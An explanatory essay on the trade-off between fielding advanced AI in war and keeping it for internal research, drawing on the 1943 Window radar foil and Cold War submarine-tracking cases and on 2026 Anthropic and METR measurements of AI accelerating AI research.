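# Strategic trade-offs between fielding advanced AI in war and keeping it for internal research

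## What a state chooses between when it fields AI or keeps it for research

A state with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) available can use it against adversaries or for secret research. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can use it to find targets, break into networks or sort intercepted messages. Researchers can use it to make discoveries and build better AI. Both uses draw on the same machines and engineers, and an adversary can study whatever a state uses against it. The choice resembles the older one of when to reveal a secret weapon, though the nature of AI makes it different in some ways.

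The AI systems discussed here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training and running it takes compute, the computing capacity of large numbers of specialised chips.

### A state eight months ahead

Suppose that country A's best model has a lead of eight months over country B's. A lead here means the time a rival would need, at its present pace, to reach the capability the leader has now. A has three options:

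- **Fielding** is using the system in military or intelligence operations against an adversary. A's intelligence service might use the model to get into B's military networks.
- **Internal research use** is running the system only inside its developer or a state programme, to do research, including research on its successor.
- **Restricted access** lies in between. A few chosen users, such as an intelligence agency and the companies that run A's power grid, get a system that the public does not.

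Ordinary public release is a further possibility, and it gives B the same access as any other customer.

A can put the same model to several uses at once. Unlike a bomb, a model is not used up when it is used, and A can run copies in a laboratory, a headquarters and a power company at the same time. The trade-offs come from chips, engineers and secrecy. Every running copy occupies chips that could have done something else. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and in ten of the interviews limited compute came up as a reason for companies to keep their best research models inside. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. Engineers are also scarce, and the people best able to install the model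 on classified networks and repair it when it fails are often building the next model. Secrecy is more awkward than either, because A cannot divide it between uses as it can divide chips.

The trade-off also depends on how quickly A could move chips between the two uses. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, proposes measuring the time from a political decision to use a country's computing for a national purpose until that capacity is online. If this takes days, A can keep its models on research in peacetime and still field them in a crisis, but if it takes months, A has to choose in advance.

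Suppose, using invented numbers, that A starts eight months ahead of B. If A keeps its model for internal research for a year, it makes as much progress as B would make in fifteen months. B makes twelve months' progress in that time, so A's lead grows to eleven months. If A instead gives half its chips to the armed forces, it makes only thirteen months' progress, and B saves three months of work by watching A. A's lead then shrinks to six months. A gets a year of military results, but its lead is five months shorter than if it had kept the model inside.

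Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much five months matter, and opinions differ widely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) surveys writers who think a lead of only months could be decisive, because AI that does AI research might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. If AI improves gradually, five months matter about as much as they would in any other important technology.

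America's current AI lead over China is realistically about eight months, though that estimate is shaky. On Epoch AI's index of model capability, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, the writing of the visible parts of websites and apps. Axios covered this under the title *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

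A week later, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested the same model at hacking. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 also failed in all 41 attempts to turn a known flaw in browser software into full control over what the program runs, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 of 41. The lead was therefore close to nothing in one skill and large in another, so a state considering war needs to know its lead in the relevant military skill.

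The lead also depends on how much the leader exposes. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The more of B's progress is borrowed, the more A slows B down by keeping its models internal.

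### A kept AI can work on its successor

Keeping a weapon in storage preserves only the advantage of surprise, whereas a model kept in the laboratory can write code, run experiments and help train its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described his company's model Claude as already doing this. In the full cycle, called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) picture a company that goes from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and they expect whoever leads to be best placed to extend that lead. Sceptics answer that returns to such research may diminish, and the case for keeping a model for research depends heavily on whether they are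 right.

Other kinds of research could also help in war. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Ten years would then bring a century of progress in finding submarines, while navies would still be sailing submarines they had designed for the old pace of progress. A state could make these advances without ever fielding the model it used for the research.

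Keeping a model for research also has disadvantages, most plainly the loss of time. If state A keeps its model in the laboratory for eight months and state B keeps up its pace, B will then have an equally good model. A will have gained only the successor it developed while waiting, so keeping the model is in effect a bet on that successor. The model may also get less testing in the laboratory than it would outside. Stix and colleagues warn that a company may find the security and safety problems of an internal system only after its own staff have come to rely on it.

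Keeping AI secret may still alarm B, which knows that A has AI laboratories but can only guess at what goes on in them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, which makes inspection intrusive and B's guess hard to check. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. A frightened B might consider a preventive attack to stop A from becoming stronger later. Pruet and colleagues, considering a similar case, reason that the state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but that waiting may look worse to it than war if they arrive abruptly and decide the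 contest.

### What fielding gives away and what it brings

When a state fields a system, its rival B first learns that such a system is possible, which is enough for B to know that the research is worth paying for. B can also learn how the system behaves, including how fast it works, what it looks for and which mistakes it repeats. With luck or good spies, B may get a full or partial copy by stealing the weights, capturing equipment or distilling the outputs. All of this contributes to capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from those who had it first to others through copying, theft, imitation or independent discovery.

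Fielding also gives B the chance to prepare a countermeasure, a change that makes the weapon or method less effective. B does not need AI as good as A's to do this. It may only need to move a headquarters or fix the flaw that let A's software in. A loses the most with a clandestine capability, a military capability that loses most of its effect once the adversary learns of it. One example is a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, because an attack that uses the flaw can reveal it to the defender.

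Some of this information gets out of laboratories anyway. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Fielding AI changes how fast the information leaks and how much detail B gets.

Fielding AI also has military benefits to weigh against these losses, since it can find targets, enter networks and stop attacks. A state at war may need those benefits immediately, because a longer lead next year will not help if it loses this year. Operations also yield data that no laboratory has. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network and acknowledged that it lacked the active defenders and the penalty for setting off alarms that an AI would face against a real adversary.

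Trained users may be the most underrated benefit of fielding AI. Many of the senior national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed said the decisive factor was adoption, meaning whether armed forces can work AI into their doctrine and decisions. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb the technology to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) also argues that organisation, culture and doctrine, along with the technology, will shape AI's effect on the military balance. If A spends a year on internal research alone, it gets better models, but its officers don't learn when to distrust them. This is a strong argument for fielding, although exercises and restricted access can provide some of the same experience at less risk.

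Finally, fielding can deter. Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect it to fail or to bring them more harm than gain, so a capability that B has never heard of cannot deter B. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, examines this problem in long peacetime rivalries. Revealing part of a capability may even be more useful than revealing all of it. *Selective Disclosure*, by Mahnken, notes that a state can reveal just enough to make competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand.

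### Weights, products and discoveries

"Advanced AI" can mean three different things in this discussion, and a state that guards one of them may still lose another.

The weights are the model itself. If B gets them, A's loss is close to total, because B can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and A cannot take the copy back. A can field the model without putting the weights at risk by keeping it in a data centre at home and having it answer over a communications link, so that B sees at most its answers and their effects. If the link is too slow or too easy to jam, and A puts the weights on a drone or in a forward headquarters instead, any machine it loses may give B a copy.

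A product is what a developer builds on the weights, such as an assistant for intelligence analysts or a system that proposes targets. It leaks gradually through use, and A can change it in response. It also need not contain the best model. One researcher told Field and colleagues that companies will train a large model, hold it back because of the risk of distillation, and distil it themselves into cheaper models for customers. A state could likewise field a weaker model and keep the stronger one for research. B would then learn less about the frontier, but A's soldiers would have weaker software.

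A discovery is something the model has found, such as a new material or a weakness in a method of encryption. Anyone who knows it can use it without the model. It may fit on a page, so a single employee could leak it, and no new version of the model would make it secret again. A rival can also make the same discovery independently. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it private for years before others described it openly. Pruet and colleagues use this example to show that any clever enough person, or good enough AI, can discover facts about the physical world or mathematics without stealing them.

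AI probably shortens how long such secrets last. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of a cryptography project that needs half a dozen experts from different fields of mathematics. AI attempts at the same project may cost so little that they make sense even if each has only a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success. A rival with enough compute can therefore try many times, so A cannot count on B's lack of mathematicians to protect a discovery. But A can still avoid choosing between fielding the model and keeping it for research, by keeping the model and fielding only what it has discovered.

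### Who decides

The discussion so far has treated A as a single decision-maker, but in the United States no official owns a frontier model. Private companies build them, with budgets that few governments match. Pruet and colleagues put American private investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024, compared with about $140 billion for all of the US Department of Defense's research, development and testing in 2025. The state therefore has to carry out its choice through contracts to use a model, orders that require or forbid certain actions, and rules on who may have access.

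Fielding has relied mostly on contracts. The Pentagon has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). But a contract leaves the supplier with a say. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats that year's public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a sign that a supplier's rules can begin to limit what a state can do. It recommends that the state own the software that authorises and records each use, and treat the models as replaceable parts. That works when several companies have models of about equal strength, but when one company is months ahead, replacing its model means giving up the lead.

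Companies' reasons for keeping or releasing a model may differ from the state's. In interviews by Field and colleagues, the most common reason for keeping a research-capable model internal was to avoid helping competitors. The most common reason for releasing it was money, since the companies depend on investors and have to show revenue. OpenAI made its own decision to hold GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. A government that wants a model kept internal for longer has to know that the model exists, and then either compensate the company for lost sales or forbid the sales.

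*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes China and Russia, by contrast, as practising civil-military fusion, a policy of joining civilian industry to military needs. Rivals may also fail to distinguish between American companies and the American state. According to a study quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint*, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of Google's subsidiary DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. A company's system can therefore alarm a foreign government even if the company's own government never asked for it.

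Evidence about these choices is lopsided because results in war reach the news, while a kept model's contributions to research stay mostly secret. That makes it easy to overrate fielding, and just as easy to credit secret laboratories with more than they have done. The same questions apply to the radar foil of 1943 and the AI systems of 2026. What did the state gain by fielding the technology that it could not have gained by waiting? Did it give rivals a copy, a piece of knowledge or only time to prepare? How fast did rivals respond, compared with the lead the state had when it began?

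## Radar foil in 1943 and submarine tracking in the Cold War

In April 1942 the British Chiefs of Staff approved Window, a cheap new weapon against German radar, then changed their minds. It consisted of bundles of metallised paper strips, which bomber crews first dropped over Germany in July 1943. Radar finds an aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the echo, and a metal strip about half as long as the radar's wavelength gives a far stronger echo than its size would suggest. One bundle scattered in the air could look like a bomber on the operator's screen, and hundreds would fill the screen with false bombers and hide the real ones.

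German night defence depended heavily on radar. Ground stations guided each fighter towards a particular bomber, the fighter closed in with a small radar of its own, and other sets aimed the anti-aircraft guns. Window was expected to disrupt all of these radars at once.

### Why Britain held Window back

The Chiefs of Staff changed their minds after a warning from Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser. He pointed out that the foil would jam night-fighter radar as well as the sets that aimed guns. Britain's night fighters carried such radar, so German bombers could also use foil over London. In the British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, Webster and Frankland (1961) find the decision surprising because it let a small and shrinking German bomber force deny an important advantage to a larger and growing British one.

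The secret was already leaking. Airmen gossiped about Window, the *Daily Mirror* printed a cartoon inspired by it, and officials tried to protect it by spreading a rumour that the trials had failed. In October 1942 British scientific intelligence reported that it was certain the Germans understood the principle. German scientists had in fact developed their own foil, under the name Düppel, according to Wikipedia's *Chaff (countermeasure)*. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, the Germans shelved the idea because they feared giving the British a tool against German radar.

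By late 1942 Germany already knew about radar foil, so British silence could at most make Germany hesitate to use it, which was a weaker reason to wait. The scientist Sir Henry Tizard argued that Britain should start using foil at once, since the secret was out. The head of Fighter Command still feared for his night fighters, and at a meeting that November even Bomber Command's representative did not press for its use.

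The objection eventually lost force because Britain was losing far more bombers than Germany. In March 1943 the Air Staff estimated that Window would save 35 per cent of the bombers the Germans were shooting down. Webster and Frankland call this optimistic, because it assumed that fighters and guns would hit nothing without radar. Between 1 April and 14 July 1943 Britain lost 858 bombers and Germany about 27. Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, calculated that Window might have saved 230 British bombers and 16 German ones in those months.

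Even so, the Chiefs of Staff waited until the invasion of Sicily was safely under way, in case Germany copied the foil there. At the deciding meeting on 15 July, Herbert Morrison, the minister in charge of civil defence, was still worried about raids on British cities, but Churchill took responsibility for using the foil.

### Hamburg and the German response

On the night of 24 July, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg with orders to drop a bundle of foil every minute as they neared the city. British listeners overheard confusion among German controllers and pilots, and bomber crews saw searchlights sweeping the sky aimlessly. Twelve bombers, or 1.5 per cent, failed to return. The loss rate in the last six heavy raids on Hamburg before Window had been 6.1 per cent, which would have meant 48 bombers that night. The raid killed about 1,500 people, and three more raids over the following nine nights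 devastated the city.

The Germans recognised the foil on the second night, during a raid on Essen. Their ground controllers could no longer pick out single bombers, so two nights later they began broadcasting a running commentary on the course and height of the whole stream and left the pilots to find targets by eye. Bomber loss rates in the four Hamburg raids rose from 1.5 per cent to 2.2, 3.5 and 4.0 per cent. Some of that rise was normal, because repeated raids on one city always let the defenders concentrate there.

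By October a single controller could sometimes direct almost the entire night-fighter force. Britain jammed the commentary, broadcast false instructions to German pilots and sent fast Mosquito aircraft to drop target markers on the wrong city. These tricks also worked best while they were new. Webster and Frankland's figures for the major raids on German targets show how the advantage faded:

| Period | Bombers sent | Failed to return | Loss rate |
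|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Ruhr, March to July 1943, before Window | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| Four Hamburg raids, 24 July to 2 August 1943 | 3,095 | 86 | 2.8% |
| All major raids, 24 July to mid-November 1943, including Hamburg | 17,021 | 695 | 4.1% |
| Battle of Berlin, November 1943 to March 1944 | 20,224 | 1,047 | 5.2% |

Without the four Hamburg raids, the loss rate for that summer and autumn was 4.4 per cent, only slightly below the rate before Window. A tour of duty was thirty sorties, so a crew had about a 43 per cent chance of finishing its tour at a loss rate of 2.8 per cent, and about a 20 per cent chance at 5.2 per cent. At the end of the winter, on 30 March 1944, 94 of 795 bombers did not return from a raid on Nuremberg. Bomber Command then stopped its massed raids on major German cities until the air war had turned in its favour.

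The figures do not isolate the effect of Window. The winter raids went deeper into Germany, which gave the fighters more time, and the fighter force itself was improving. Webster and Frankland believe that losses would have risen in the summer of 1943 if Britain had kept bombing without the foil. The foil also kept hampering the anti-aircraft guns after the fighters had adapted. The share of bombers that came home damaged fell from 11.5 per cent in the Ruhr battle to 6.6 per cent in the months after it, although the Ruhr also had more guns than most places.

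### What the delay cost

The Chiefs of Staff estimated that using Window from 1 April 1943 would have saved 286 bombers and their crews by mid-July. Those bombers made up a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength, and at seven men to a heavy bomber, their crews came to roughly 2,000 airmen.

The estimate is probably too high. It relies on Window working at full strength for three and a half months, but the Germans began to counter it after three days. At the Ruhr loss rate, the British would have lost about 800 bombers in the major raids between late July and mid-November, instead of 695. A saving of around 100 bombers in nearly four months therefore looks more realistic, or somewhat more if losses would have risen without Window. However, the Chiefs' figure covers less than a quarter of the sixteen-month delay.

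A better argument for waiting than the risk of copying is that Window could surprise the Germans only once, and in 1942 Bomber Command was too small and too inaccurate to gain much from it. By July 1943 it had more heavy bombers and a radar that could pick out a coastal city like Hamburg in the dark. But Britain had not used the time to get Window ready. In April 1943, a year after the first approval, factories were making too little foil and cutting it to the wrong size, and an automatic launcher was still eighteen months away.

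Britain feared that Germany would copy Window, and Germany certainly could have, since it had invented the same thing. But Webster and Frankland find that Germany made little effective use of foil, either against England or in the Mediterranean. By June 1943 the Air Ministry thought Germany could steadily send only 10 to 15 long-range bombers against Britain. Cherwell had correctly seen that the weapon would work for both sides, but he and the Chiefs were much slower to ask how much each side would gain if both had it. By 1943 Portal put the gains at 230 bombers to 16 in Britain's favour.

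### How the Soviet Union learned that its submarines were not hidden

American tracking of Soviet missile submarines was a better-kept secret, at least at first. Such submarines carry nuclear missiles and hide so that their country can still strike back after a surprise attack. In the 1960s, Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to patrol fairly close to the American coast to reach any targets. They were also noisy. The US Navy listened for them with microphones on the seabed and sent its own submarines to follow them.

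Austin Long, who with Brendan Green developed a theory of when states reveal secret weapons, explained the secrecy in an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). American officials believed the tracking would warn them if Moscow was preparing for a major war, and they had few other sources of warning. They also thought the Soviets could fix the weakness fairly easily if they understood it. Some fixes would have taken almost no effort. The USS *Batfish* followed one Soviet submarine that was easier to track because it came up to periscope depth twice a day on a rigid schedule.

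John Walker, a Navy communications specialist with debts, gave the secret away. He and a spy ring that included several of his relatives sold information to the Soviet Union for nearly twenty years, according to The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* (2020). The U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and Walkers* recounts that the material let the Soviets decipher naval messages the Americans thought secure. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, ending what USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) calls the biggest espionage leak in the Navy's history.

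The Soviets had no reason to announce what they knew, and the Americans took some time to work out what had happened. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* compares the case with Germany's trust in its Enigma cipher machine during the Second World War. It quotes a judgment that the Germans believed Enigma was secure because they wanted to believe it, and suggests the same may have been true of the Americans in the Walker years.

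According to Long, the Soviet Union then radically changed its submarine programme. It built missiles with much longer ranges and kept the submarines that carried them close to home, so the Americans had to look for them in waters that Soviet forces defended. Green and Long (2017) write in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the United States needed years to recover even some of its ability to track them. The National Interest adds that the Soviet Victor III, a much quieter class of submarine, supposedly became known in some naval circles as the Walker submarine.

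It is less certain how much of this Walker caused. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) attributes the move to home waters to longer-range missiles, general improvement in Western tracking and an old Soviet preference for defence, without mentioning Walker. American officials had also expected Soviet submarines to become harder to track in time. Walker probably sped up a change that was already coming, so the United States lost its tracking advantage years earlier than it otherwise would have.

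In the 1980s the Navy instead talked openly about its tracking, including in testimony to Congress, because it had become confident that Soviet shipyards could not build truly quiet submarines for a long time, whatever they learned. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets the mountain of American military industry and convince them it was too high to climb. Long judges the policy fairly effective. The Navy seems to have been a little overconfident, since the Victor III was evidence that Soviet designers were learning to build quieter boats. The message was also dangerous, because a government that doubts its missile submarines will survive has more reason to fire first in a crisis.

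### Uniqueness and ease of response

Green and Long built their theory around the conflict between secrecy and deterrence. They illustrate it with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will end all life on earth if the United States attacks, but the machine deters nobody because it is kept secret. The owner of a real clandestine capability cannot simply announce it, because a bare claim sounds like a bluff. A demonstration convinces the enemy but may also show him what to fix.

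Many scholars had concluded from this that states would nearly always hide such capabilities. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, for instance, thought a new weapon was most useful if a state saved it for war. Green and Long replied that the choice depends on the capability's uniqueness (whether the state has other ways to do the same job) and on how easily and quickly the adversary could respond.

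| | Adversary could respond easily | Response would be slow or difficult |
|---|---|---|
| **No other way to do the job** | Conceal: submarine tracking in the 1960s | Mixed: depends on how long the fix would take |
| **Several ways to do the job** | Mixed: depends on what the disclosure would gain | Reveal: radio intercepts in 1983 |

After Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released American recordings of Soviet air-defence radio to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Green and Long reason that the recordings revealed a useful but replaceable source, and that the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy would resist the expense of changing its radios and procedures. Their example at the other extreme is Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. Washington kept it secret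 because the Soviets could probably have closed the gaps it exploited, and they may later have done so anyway.

Secrecy also makes a capability harder for its owner to use. Green and Long describe classified war games in which most players lack clearance for the secret programmes, so the organisers ask them to trust that something will work. One participant called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon nobody has practised with in realistic conditions may perform worse than expected in battle, and Window's missing launchers support his point.

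A state can also get some deterrence without giving up the secret by revealing a weapon's effect and hiding its mechanism. Green and Long give the example of stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials return very little radar echo. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that these aircraft worked while misleading them about how. French intelligence had obtained a file on what the KGB was trying to learn about Western technology, so the Americans knew which false details the KGB would welcome. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Mahnken likewise counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the successes of late Cold War disclosure.

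This evidence is suggestive at best. The account of the deception comes partly from one of its planners, and the Soviets might have failed to counter stealth even without the false documents. Still, the method is attractive because a state can convince its rival that an aircraft can get through without revealing how.

### Copying, war and crisis

Britain held back Window, a working weapon, for sixteen months of a major war because it feared that Germany would copy it and use it against Britain. This is an awkward counterexample to Long's view that major war is the easy case. He says a state that may lose everything will simply use whatever it has. Neither uniqueness nor ease of response captures Britain's worry, since a weapon can be hard to counter but easy to copy.

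David Allison and Stephen Herzog's objection, published with Green and Long's reply in *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), concerns such capability diffusion. The risk is greatest when a weapon is easy to make once an enemy knows about it, as with strips of foil. It was lower for quiet submarines and stealthy aircraft, which the Soviets knew for years were possible but could not match without the industry to build them. It therefore makes sense to add to Green and Long's two tests by asking how easily an enemy could copy a capability and who would gain more if both sides had it. For Britain in 1943, the answers would have favored using Window much earlier.

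Crises are harder to judge than wars, but Long doubts that revealing a capability in one is usually worth it. The adversary may back down, repair the weakness it has learned about and return to the dispute two years later. The state that revealed the capability will then have given up its advantage for a short delay, unless it used the crisis to settle something lasting, such as a border. He sees more value in disclosure during long peacetime rivalries, when it can influence what the other side builds.

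Jensen (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study written with three colleagues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, is more favourable to disclosure in a crisis. It uses a mathematical model of two rival states and finds three situations in which revealing a secret capability makes sense:

- A much stronger state can reveal one in place of moving forces or fighting, if its rival has underestimated it. The rival has to notice the disclosure and draw the right conclusion.
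- When the two sides are about equal and one is gambling, the other can reveal a capability to make the gamble look worse. This takes good intelligence on how the rival's leaders think.
- A state whose forces have done badly in another war can reveal something new to restore its reputation. Jensen expects Russia to do this more than the United States, after its losses in Ukraine.

The last case complicates the other two because, if weak states also have a motive to unveil new weapons, a rival cannot take an unveiling as proof of strength. In a crisis, the rival also has little time to check. Jensen concedes that pressure to reveal can cause escalation or give an adversary time to prepare. The conditions are best read as a minimum. A state that cannot meet them should probably stay silent, and meeting them still leaves Long's question of what happens two years later.

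### Applying this to AI

Green and Long's tests carry over to AI when applied to a particular use rather than the whole model. A defender can easily counter an attack through a single software flaw, but cannot take away the model's general skill at finding flaws. The United States could therefore lose one operation by revealing it but keep most of the ability that made it possible.

How fast a rival responds depends on what it has to change. German controllers adopted a new procedure within three days, whereas the Soviets had to build missiles and submarines. The American lead over China is about eight months. A countermeasure that needs only new procedures would arrive almost at once, while one that needs a new generation of equipment would arrive after the lead had ended. The leader can also keep advancing. One of Mahnken's criteria for disclosure is how quickly the revealing state can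 take its next step, and a state whose models improve every few months does well on that criterion.

A country should also be able to show what its AI can do while hiding how it works, especially if the model stays in a guarded data centre. But this protects AI less well than it protected stealth aircraft, because a rival laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Soviet engineers could not learn to build a stealth aircraft by watching one fly. In an interview published as Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead at six to nine months and said that it might be closer to eighteen without distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument, and the eighteen-month figure is a guess. If it is even roughly right, copying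 matters at least as much for AI as it did for radar foil.

Neither historical case has an equivalent to using AI for internal research. Foil did not improve in a warehouse, so every month of waiting was a loss unless it preserved the surprise or gave the bomber force time to grow. A state that expects a better successor to its model has a reason to wait that Britain never had, but it still needs to practise. A government that keeps its model for research and expects to field it in an emergency could lack the means to do so, just as Bomber Command had no launcher for its foil in April 1943.

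Walker's spying shows that a side can lose its lead without knowing it. A rival that stole a model's weights would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the owner might go on making decisions as if it were still ahead. Checking for theft is therefore part of deciding whether to wait.

Disclosure may also change how carefully both sides build their systems. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to develop a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. Each state can go faster by taking less care. Learning a rival's true position gives states more reason to cut corners if the race is close and less if it is not. An American demonstration that revealed a lead of two years might therefore make the race safer, while one that revealed a lead of two months could make it more dangerous,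 even if it deterred an attack.

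## AI companies using their own models for AI research

A model kept for internal research is more valuable than a weapon kept in storage only if it speeds up research. In 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much its Claude models speed up its research, and from August to October it let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, and that AI was probably the main cause. If that is right, a state that moves its best models and chips from research to war now gives up much more research progress than it would have two years ago.

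### What Anthropic measured

Models' contribution to AI research is easiest to measure in code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that work other than coding can limit the overall gain. If deciding what to try takes half of a researcher's time and gets no faster, even instant coding can only double what the researcher achieves. Much of the new code is therefore probably work that nobody would have bothered with before. In April, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a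 thousandfold. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do this, but the fixes, though useful, did not bring the next model four years closer.

Staff opinion is weaker evidence still. Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams in March, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, as without AI. Developers have misjudged such gains before. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) covers a trial in early 2025 in which developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools while believing that the tools sped them up. Later data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggest that newer models do help. But METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey in that report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because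 the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

Anthropic also tests each new model's research skills directly by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The company warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has.

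In a harder test, teams of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

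People still seem to be better at judging what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed its models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 per cent of the time. But on 127 moments when researchers had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

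In September, Anthropic tried to measure the use of AI across all its research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. A report by the Chinese news site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how the company estimated the first of these. Staff drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records and messages and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and another copy of Claude graded each kind on a six-level scale from no AI to full autonomy.

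By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude ran none of the work entirely alone, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent. A rise that steep is hard to dismiss as a grading error, although Claude graded its own contribution. The measure also doesn't capture how much faster research is going. If Claude leads mainly the easier tasks, research as a whole may go only slightly faster.

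### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the speed of AI research at Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount. The figures below come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

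METR estimated the acceleration partly from an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR judged overall that the pace had doubled, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

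All of this concerns tasks with clear instructions and clear answers, and METR is unsure how far it extends to messier work. Readers also have to take a lot on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One reason to believe the estimate anyway is that it surprised people who had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

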